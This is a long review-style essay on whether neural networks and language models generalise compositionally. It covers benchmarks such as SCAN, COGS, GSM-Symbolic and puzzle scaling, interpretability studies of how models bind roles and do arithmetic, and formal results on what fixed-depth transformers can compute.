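| CGPS, a network designed with SCAN in mind | 98.8 | 20.3 | 7.1 |
| Synth, a hybrid | 100 | 100 | not tested |

Pretraining almost solved the "jump" test. Furrer and colleagues suggest that it places similar words close together inside the network, so the model can use "jump" wherever "run" has appeared. Pretraining also makes the test easier than it looks, since the English text used for it contains "jump" in thousands of combinations. On longer action lists, pretraining lowered the average score.

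Synth beat every transformer in the table. Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained its neural part to write a symbolic grammar that explains a set of examples, and the grammar then handles commands of any length. But they had to train it on many grammars built to resemble SCAN's, and Furrer and colleagues expected it to need substantial changes to work on CFQ. CGPS shows the risk of such tailoring, because it did well on "jump" but worse than a plain transformer on CFQ.

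SCAN is also a narrow test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on it may not require strong generalisation. Convolutional networks, an older design, got 69 per cent of the "jump" commands right, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's COGS (2020) tests whether a network can interpret a familiar word in a new grammatical role. The training data might include "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the network must then produce the logical form of "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on the new ones. Because the training data contained every word and every role, the low scores are close to the gap that Fodor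 and Pylyshyn predicted.

Language models later closed most of the gap on SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99 per cent right on every version of the test, including the longer action lists, compared with 16 per cent for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. They did not train it on SCAN, but SCAN had been public for years and may have been in its training data. Because the examples supplied the method, the result shows that the model could follow it but is weaker evidence that the model would have found it on its own.

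### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023, training a transformer with a different method called meta-learning. Each training episode used a new, randomly generated miniature language. The network was given a few example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret further phrases in that language. Memorising word meanings did not help because they changed in every episode, so the network had to learn how to work out rules from examples and apply them to new combinations.

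Participants in a task of the same kind saw nonsense words paired with rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour, and others for an operation such as repeating the previous colour three times or swapping the order of two parts. People gave the answer the rules required about 81 per cent of the time, within the 70 to 90 per cent range that Santoro and colleagues cite. The network did so about as often.

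People tended to make certain errors, such as treating every word as standing for one circle or keeping the circles in the order of the words when the rule called for a swap. Lake and Baroni trained the network partly on people's answers, and it made similar errors. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such networks fit the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models, which are too systematic.

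This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because an ordinary transformer became about as systematic as people through training alone, and people turned out to be less systematic than the argument assumed. However, the training episodes came from a symbolic grammar that people had written, so the network practised the skill being tested. Lake's earlier version of the method, which Furrer and colleagues include in their comparison, scored 99.9 per cent on SCAN's "jump" test but 16.6 per cent on longer action lists. The 2023 version also failed on the longer lists.

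### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Its questions are public, so they may have been in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made versions with one or two extra conditions, and others, called NoOp, with an irrelevant remark. In one NoOp question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

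The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the problems had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

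The evidence that changing a problem's names and numbers affects models' scores is thin. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues calculate how much scores would vary by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100·p·(1 − p)), which is 4 when p = 0.8. Its scores on 50 such sets of questions would then range over more than ten points by chance. Ivanova and colleagues found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new questions and one, Llama3-8b, did better.

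Even among the four models with significant changes, the results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b look doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical scores and margins on the new questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version, although the two scored 50 and 33 on the originals. The same is true of the two versions of Llama3-8b, so someone probably copied a row.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) avoided this problem by running 20 of the open models again. Using a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others, the researchers found a significant change in scores for eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. When the models answered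 by writing Python code, which an interpreter then ran, larger numbers no longer lowered the scores significantly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will answer every renamed copy correctly, so any variation is a bad sign. This standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but few people would meet it over 5,000 questions.

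The results for questions with extra conditions hold up better. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97.1 per cent of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers were correct when questions had two extra conditions. If such a question takes eight calculations, about 79 per cent of answers should contain no arithmetic errors (0.971⁸ ≈ 0.79). The model scored 41.8 per cent, so most of its failures must come from setting up the problem wrongly. However, these questions are also harder, not just different on the surface. GPT-4o lost only seven points on them and o1-preview two.

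**Irrelevant remarks.** Ivanova and colleagues found that this drop was significant for every model. But some of the remarks may be ambiguous, since a person could reasonably wonder why a question mentions small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp questions, so Opus wrote new remarks for 945 questions. With all of these included, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, no model lost more than two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

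GPT-4o's drop disappeared too, so the choice of remarks mattered more than the improvement in models since 2024. This partly vindicates the older models, but the sample was only 117 questions, and a second automatic judge kept about three times as many remarks as GPT-5.5 did. The language model used to remove confusing questions may also have removed the ones that language models get wrong. Ambiguity does not explain every failure in the original study. One question gave current prices for school supplies and mentioned that they had been 10 per cent cheaper last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10 per cent off when asked what the buyer should pay now.

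### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the N − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

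DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini solved small versions of each puzzle, did worse as the puzzles grew, and then failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought near the collapse point, although they had room for longer ones. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a basic limit on reasoning.

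Critics raised several objections, and the revised paper answers them.

**Unsolvable puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but in the first version of their paper Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for failing to find one. Critics rightly objected, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes. The remaining results still count against the models, which mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs need only 11 crossings.

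**Output limits.** The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000, so the largest puzzles would not fit. Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) concedes that the collapse came well before that limit, and argues that the models chose to cut long lists short, sometimes giving length as the reason. That may explain some failures on large puzzles, but it cannot explain wrong moves early in the list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255.

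The most damaging objection to the claim of a basic limit is that small slips accumulate over a long solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 255 moves, 18.2 per cent of the time. If its slips were independent, it was getting about 99.33 per cent of moves right, since 0.9933²⁵⁵ is about 0.18. The same accuracy per move predicts a success rate of 43 per cent for seven disks and 3 per cent for nine, which would look like a collapse on a graph even though the model was no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, so this test doesn't rule out slips.

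Slips explain other failures less well. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before the 50th with 12. In the river-crossing puzzle it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues think large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. If so, familiarity mattered more than length there, as a pattern-matching account would predict.

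A short program can print every move for any number of disks, but Shojaee and colleagues reasonably did not let the models run code, because they wanted to test reasoning rather than the ability to get an answer. They also question whether a model that cannot carry out steps reliably could write complex code. Later models have largely removed this doubt by completing software tasks that take people hours. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which their accuracy collapsed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

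### Arithmetic by length

Multiplication is a cleaner test than word problems or puzzles because each problem has one correct answer and no ambiguous wording. There are also too many cases for a model to memorise, with about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers alone. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, plus additions and carries.

Without tools or written steps, length hurts even addition. Ivanova and colleagues asked two small models for sums and fitted the results to a curve:

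P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·D − c·K))

where D is the total number of digits in the two numbers and K the number of carries. For Llama-3-8B, a, b and c were 7.35, 0.417 and 0.213. For Phi-3.5-mini, they were 3.95, 0.257 and 0.023. The table shows what the curves give if half the columns produce a carry.

| Length of each number | Llama-3-8B (%) | Phi-3.5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 99.6 | 94.8 |
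| Four digits | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Six digits | 84.7 | 68.8 |

Results for multiplication are much worse. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent of the time. Slips alone would not cause such a steep fall. Three-digit multiplication needs nine digit products and four-digit multiplication needs 16, so with a constant slip rate per digit product, GPT-4 would have got about 39 per cent of the four-digit problems right (0.59^(16/9) ≈ 0.39). GPT-4 seems to have had no reliable method for the longer problems.

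Written steps help models multiply longer numbers. Yuntian Deng found in 2024 that GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four, while o1, with its long chain of thought, managed up to about nine by nine. Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber also trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, on multiplication. With ordinary training it could not get beyond four by four. They then trained it with the intermediate steps written out and removed these steps a few at a time, until the model gave only the answer. It reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on nine-digit numbers. The network was therefore large enough to multiply such numbers, but it did not learn how from questions and answers alone. Researchers have since studied the inner workings of such networks to find out why.

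When a model can use Python, the length of the numbers hardly matters, because Python multiplies whole numbers of any size exactly and the model only has to copy the digits correctly. In word problems, the model must also set up the calculation. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Safal Shrestha and others in which larger numbers made models worse at setting up problems, even when outside software did the arithmetic.

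### Programs with the names changed

Code allows the same kind of test, because a programmer can rename anything in a program without changing what it does. In 2023 Antonio Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave language models Python programs that began by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print". After the swap, a correct program must use "print" to measure a list. The models usually kept using the original names, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones, so more training data had strengthened their tendency to use the familiar names rather than their ability to follow the swap.

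Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules themselves in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They asked models to do arithmetic in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 because each column adds up to nine and carries. They also asked models to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. Models did better than guessing, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 could describe such rules correctly and still apply them less reliably than the familiar ones.

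These results are among the better evidence for pattern-matching, because the altered problems are no longer than the originals and the instructions are clear. But they come from 2023 models, mostly tested without long chains of thought. A programmer who has used "len" for 20 years would probably also make mistakes after the swap, though fewer if warned.

### When people fail the same tests

Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. The question has no answer, but 76 of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. Like o1-mini with the kiwis, they had learned that they should use every number in a school problem. The result shows that a classroom habit can replace reasoning, but not that children cannot reason.

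Griffiths and colleagues list other weaknesses that people and language models share. Both judge an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. People also lose track of deeply nested sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Linguists usually blame limited memory, since people can work out such sentences with time and paper. If limited memory excuses people, it should also excuse a transformer that fails at long multiplication in one step but succeeds when it writes down the steps.

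Slips do not explain every failure. A single failure shows only that the system did not apply the rule correctly that time, so the pattern of failures is more informative. Errors look like slips if they increase steadily with length and disappear with paper or a calculator. They look more like pattern matching if they depend on how familiar the wording is, as when a system uses "len" in its usual sense after a swap. Welleck and colleagues' integrator could integrate two powers of x separately but not their sum. This looks like pattern matching, since few people who could do the parts would fail on the sum.

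Few of these studies tested people on the same items. Without that comparison, a model that scores 80 per cent could be fragile or about as careful as an adult in Lake and Baroni's experiment.

Even a perfect match with human scores would not show how a network gets its answers. Two networks might each get 59 per cent of three-digit products right, one by doing long multiplication with occasional slips and the other by estimating the first digits and working out the last one separately. A researcher could study the differences between their wrong answers, but these are not visible in the percentage, and the output never includes the intermediate values that would show which method each network used.

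## Measurements inside trained networks

Researchers can record all the numbers a network calculates on its way to an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. This lets them directly test claims about how the network works.

### The binding problem

A network represents each word as a vector, and the simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up its word vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do "4 − 7" and "7 − 4". Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each word to its role the binding problem.

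A network could have a separate vector for every pair of word and role, such as cats-as-subject. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million vectors, and learning cats-as-subject would not help it with cats-as-object. This is essentially the kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a different solution in 1990, called tensor product representations. He called each item a filler and its position a role, gave each filler and each role its own vector, and combined them by multiplication:

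E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a table of products. The formula adds the tables for all the pairs. The weights W turn the total into a vector of the right size, and b is a fixed vector added at the end.

Suppose the letters A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" is [1, 0] and the role "second" is [0, 1]. Leaving out W and b, the two-letter strings CA and AC become

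CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

Just adding the letter codes would give 4 for both CA and AC. W and b can make the code unreadable to a person without losing any information. For example, if W turns [x, y] into [x + y, x − y], CA becomes [4, 2] and AC becomes [4, −2]. Half the sum of the two numbers still gives the first letter's code, and half their difference gives the second's.

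### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky's formula described how someone could build a network that handles structure. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky tested whether ordinary networks learn to represent structure this way without being designed to, and reported the results in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

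1. Record the vectors that a trained network produces for many inputs.
2. Choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" or "subject of the sentence".
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. Put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and count how often it still gives the right answer.

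The formula fits only vectors that satisfy certain equations. In the letter code above, for example, CA − CB + AB must equal AA, and it does: [3, 1] − [3, 2] + [1, 2] = [1, 1]. Most ways of assigning vectors to strings would break equations like this one.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks of four designs, including transformers, that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best scheme defined each letter's role by its position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks gave the right output more than 99 per cent of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours always did worse, even though it had 729 roles and the best scheme had only 21. The good fit therefore did not come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

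McCoy and colleagues studied seven open language models, among them Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. They guessed that the vector for a full stop sums up the sentence before it, and trained a separate network to rebuild the sentence from that vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the formula worked perfectly with only three roles (subject, verb and object). For more complex sentences, this network did better with the formula's vectors than with the models' own. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it rebuilt 96 per cent of sentences exactly from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors are noisy versions of the formula's.

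This experiment shows that the information is present, but a newly trained network read it. To test whether a language model itself uses the structure, another experiment ran GPT-OSS on six tasks in four domains.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96 |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76 |
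| Code | Predict the output of a short Python program | above 96 |
| Language | Make an active sentence passive | 94 |
| Language | Put a sentence into the present tense | above 96 |
| Language | Turn a statement into a question | above 96 |

Researchers replaced the vectors for every word or symbol that varied between problems, at all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS's largest loss of accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. However, the researchers built a lot of their own analysis into the roles. The code task had 3,771 roles, which they assigned using a program they wrote to parse each input. In five of the six tasks, the best-performing scheme also had more roles than any other.

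### Moving "clever"

The formula adds separate pieces, so a researcher can subtract one and add another. In the letter code, changing CA to CB means subtracting "A in second place" and adding "B in second place": [3, 1] − [0, 1] + [0, 2] = [3, 2].

McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's own vectors. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted "clever" as an adjective of the subject and added it as an adjective of the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective worked 98.0 per cent of the time, and edits that moved a whole relative clause worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even though one verb in the answer then had to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. The average success rate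 across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

Moving a word in a sentence changes both its position and its grammatical role, so the team also tested which of these the edits were changing. Consider two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth word to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. The edit made for one sentence never worked on the other. Edits were less specific to their structure with relative clauses, where an edit made for the wrong structure worked 61 per cent of the time in the worst case. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore seem to record grammatical roles, mixed with some information about position.

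### New pairs and poor fits

The formula can fit a network well even if the network uses a separate vector for every pair. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building such a network. DISCOVER fitted the pairs it was given almost perfectly but failed completely on new ones. When fitting the formula to real networks, the researchers therefore withheld some pairs, such as "doctor" as a subject, and then tested the formula on them. If fillers and roles did not combine in a regular way, the best strategy would be to assign the unfamiliar words to the empty places at random. A random assignment of n words is correct one time in n!, or one in 120 for five words.

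In preliminary checks on three of the language models, the formula was right on 86 to 90 per cent of examples with five new pairs. For GPT-OSS, with two new pairs, it scored 94 per cent or more on every task except arithmetic. Without a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary, the scores on the three language models fell to zero. This makes a failure hard to interpret, but the positive result stands because no penalty could have found a regularity that was not there.

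The formula fitted poorly in three cases:

- **Arithmetic with new pairs.** It scored 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-OSS may code numbers differently in different places. But there are few digits, and the team withheld each of 1 to 9 from one place, so the formula may simply have had too little to learn from.
- **Grammatical roles at full stops.** For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This held even when the rebuilding network had to produce a parse tree.
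- **Sorting letters into alphabetical order.** The best formula for a standard transformer got 87.1 per cent of lists right. The original order does not matter here, and a version with no positions at all worked reasonably well.

These results seem at odds with the low scores on COGS, which tests familiar words in new roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular vectors only for combinations that occur in the data. A network could then represent everything it has seen in a regular way and still have no suitable representation for a new combination.

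### Rules over arbitrary words

DISCOVER describes a network's vectors but not how the network produces or uses them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry out abstract reasoning. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "salt door salt", "tree lamp tree", "moon cup". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "moon". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "cup". The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations, and it got 95 per cent right.

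The team traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer of a transformer:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the third as a repeat of the first or of the second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict which role comes next, without yet choosing a word.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that fills that role in the unfinished example, here "moon".

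The evidence comes from swapping parts between two runs. In "salt door salt" and "door salt salt", the last word is the same but repeats a different position. The team copied a head's output at that word from the second run into the first. A head that passed on only the word would make no difference. A head that passed on the role should push the model from "moon" towards "cup". They scored each head by

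s = (z′(cup) − z′(moon)) − (z(cup) − z(moon))

where z is the model's score for a word before the swap and z′ its score afterwards. If the scores for "moon" and "cup" were 9 and 4 before and 6 and 8 afterwards, s would be 2 − (−5) = 7.

A small share of heads had high scores. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The roles were only approximately abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words. The team suggests this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

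*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines how such mechanisms arise in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and the rules were few, the networks first solved the task using simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only after further training. The mechanism did not require special features in the network's design.

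### Variables in programs

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 17-line programs and followed how it changed during training. Every line but the last assigns a value to a variable, and the last line asks for a variable's value. For example, a program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among unrelated lines, then ask for z. The network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8. Chains had up to four steps.

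The network's accuracy rose in stages. It first learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12 per cent right. Its accuracy then rose to 56 per cent when it began to favour numbers on the first two lines, which worked because long chains usually start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9 per cent.

Wu and colleagues ran each program alongside a copy with a different starting number, such as b = 3 instead of b = 8, and copied vectors from one run into the other. If copying a vector changed the answer from 8 to 3, that vector carried the value. The value moved through successive layers from the line for b to the line for q, and then to the line for z. The vectors served as a kind of memory. Values and variable names also occupied separate parts of each vector. Swapping only the part for the value changed the answer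 as predicted 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping only the part for the name did so 87.08 per cent of the time.

The network kept using its shortcut even after it learned variable binding. When the answer was on the first line, it still usually copied the number straight to the end of the program by the second layer, ignoring the variables. It followed the chain of variables only when the shortcut would have failed.

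### How language models add

Researchers have also found shortcuts in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models handle single operations on whole numbers, such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, each number up to 1,000 is one token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately. Attention heads copy the numbers to the end of the problem. Neurons, which are single units in the small networks between attention layers, then produce the answer in the second half of the model.

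One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder or to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. In a simplified case, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a procedure like column subtraction nor a memorised list of answers.

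About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce most of the model's behaviour. The team matched 91 per cent of these to a pattern on their list. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy fell no further because other patterns still supported the right answer. Problems that the model got wrong also had plenty of matching neurons, but together these boosted the right answer less.

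Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a procedure. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

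The circle with T = 10 works like a clock with ten hours, so each step of 1 turns the hand by 36 degrees. Adding 6 and 8 turns the hand 216 degrees and then 288 more, for a total of 504. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144 degrees, which is position 4. Distinguishing 14 from 4 requires the circle with T = 100 or the part that represents size.

To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark put vectors built from this formula into GPT-J and measured how much they raised the score of the right answer. The table compares this increase with those produced by the model's own vectors and by a general statistical summary of the same size.

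| Problem | Model's own vector | Statistical summary | Circles and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, whole part | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The circles describe addition and subtraction well, but for the other three problems they did worse than a summary not based on any theory. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the vectors for a and b into one for a + b, presumably using an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, with a and b as angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation.

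Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, also reports that models add numbers on circles. In its example, a model answering a question about months adds 6 and 8 on each of three circles at once, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire tested this by altering the circles inside the model.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one, which is how people write about addition.

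### Whether the findings conflict

The two sets of findings mostly concern different things. DISCOVER shows how GPT-OSS records which number is in which place, while Nikankin and colleagues studied how other models get from the numbers to an answer. A model could track the 3 and the −4 by their roles in −2 + 3 × −4 and still find their product from a collection of learned patterns. In the experiments on programs with chains of variables, one network contained both a systematic method and a shortcut, so finding one in a model doesn't rule out the other.

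The accounts of arithmetic also overlap. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 2 will distinguish even numbers from odd ones, and a neuron that responds to a wave of period 100 will favour a broad range of results. The heuristics may therefore be, at least partly, the clock method seen one neuron at a time. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models are not the main reason their descriptions differ. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of a larger collection, and the poor fits for division and multiplication support this view.

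The broader conclusions do conflict. Yang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that language models merely retrieve approximate matches, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without robust algorithms. Each team may be right about its own task, but neither result justifies a general claim about how language models reason. When the words are random, a model has to use the relation between positions, because nothing else predicts the answer. Sums of small numbers appear throughout the training data, and a model can do well on them by combining many partial patterns.

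The way numbers are split into tokens probably matters too. All the models in the two arithmetic papers' main analyses treat a small number as one token, so they cannot add digit by digit as people do. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer specifically to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases, leaving no known way for it to fail. A transformer can therefore learn exact addition, though the models above did not learn it from general training on text.

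### How far an approximation counts as a mechanism

DISCOVER's replacement test shows what information the vectors carry and in what form, but not the steps that produced them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that networks multiply filler vectors by role vectors. Their formula also covers several rival theories of how vectors could encode structure, so a good fit does not show which theory is right.

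An approximation is better evidence of a mechanism when it predicts results that were not used to fit it. The edits that moved "clever", the tests on new pairs and the swaps of variable names all provide this kind of evidence. Sorting neurons into heuristics is weaker in this respect, because the team wrote the list of patterns after looking at the neurons and counted any overlap above 60 per cent as a match. They acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped the categories. But removing the neurons matched to a problem damaged the answer much more than removing the same number of other neurons, which a meaningless classification would not explain.

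Most of these tests also used only problems that the model had answered correctly. This makes the measurements cleaner but leaves out the errors, where a rule and a shortcut differ most. If a model followed a rule on nine problems and guessed the tenth correctly, an average over all ten would look like a slightly noisy rule.

The tasks were sums of two numbers, 17-line programs and sentences built from templates, all small enough that a researcher can predict every intermediate value and then look for it. Nobody has a comparable list of the values a model should compute while translating a novel or proving a theorem, so these methods cannot yet show whether the same structures are responsible for the successes in translation, programming and mathematics.

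## Proofs about what transformers can and cannot compute

A proof can cover every input of every length and every setting of the weights, while measurements inside a network cover only the inputs a researcher tries. But the proof applies only to a simplified mathematical model of a transformer.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer that answers at once passes its input through the same number of layers, however long the input is. A longer input adds positions, which the network processes side by side, but no further rounds of processing. Long multiplication seems to need more rounds as the numbers grow. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the school method as

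sₖ = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, cₖ is a digit of the answer and rₖ is the carry. For 12 × 34, the column sums are 8, 10 and 3. The first column gives 8, the second gives 0 with a carry of 1, and the third gives 4, so the answer is 408.

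Multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products. These don't depend on each other, so a large enough layer could compute them all at once. But each carry depends on the one before, and the answer has up to 20 digits. A 12-layer network that worked out one carry per layer would run out of layers before it reached the leading digit, which is the first one it has to write.

A shallower method exists because attention can count. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over a row of zeros and ones, its output is their average, which shows how many ones there are. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists integer multiplication among the problems that a fixed number of such counting rounds can solve. Fixed depth therefore does not rule out long multiplication, and GPT-4's steep drop in accuracy between three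 and four digits needs another explanation.

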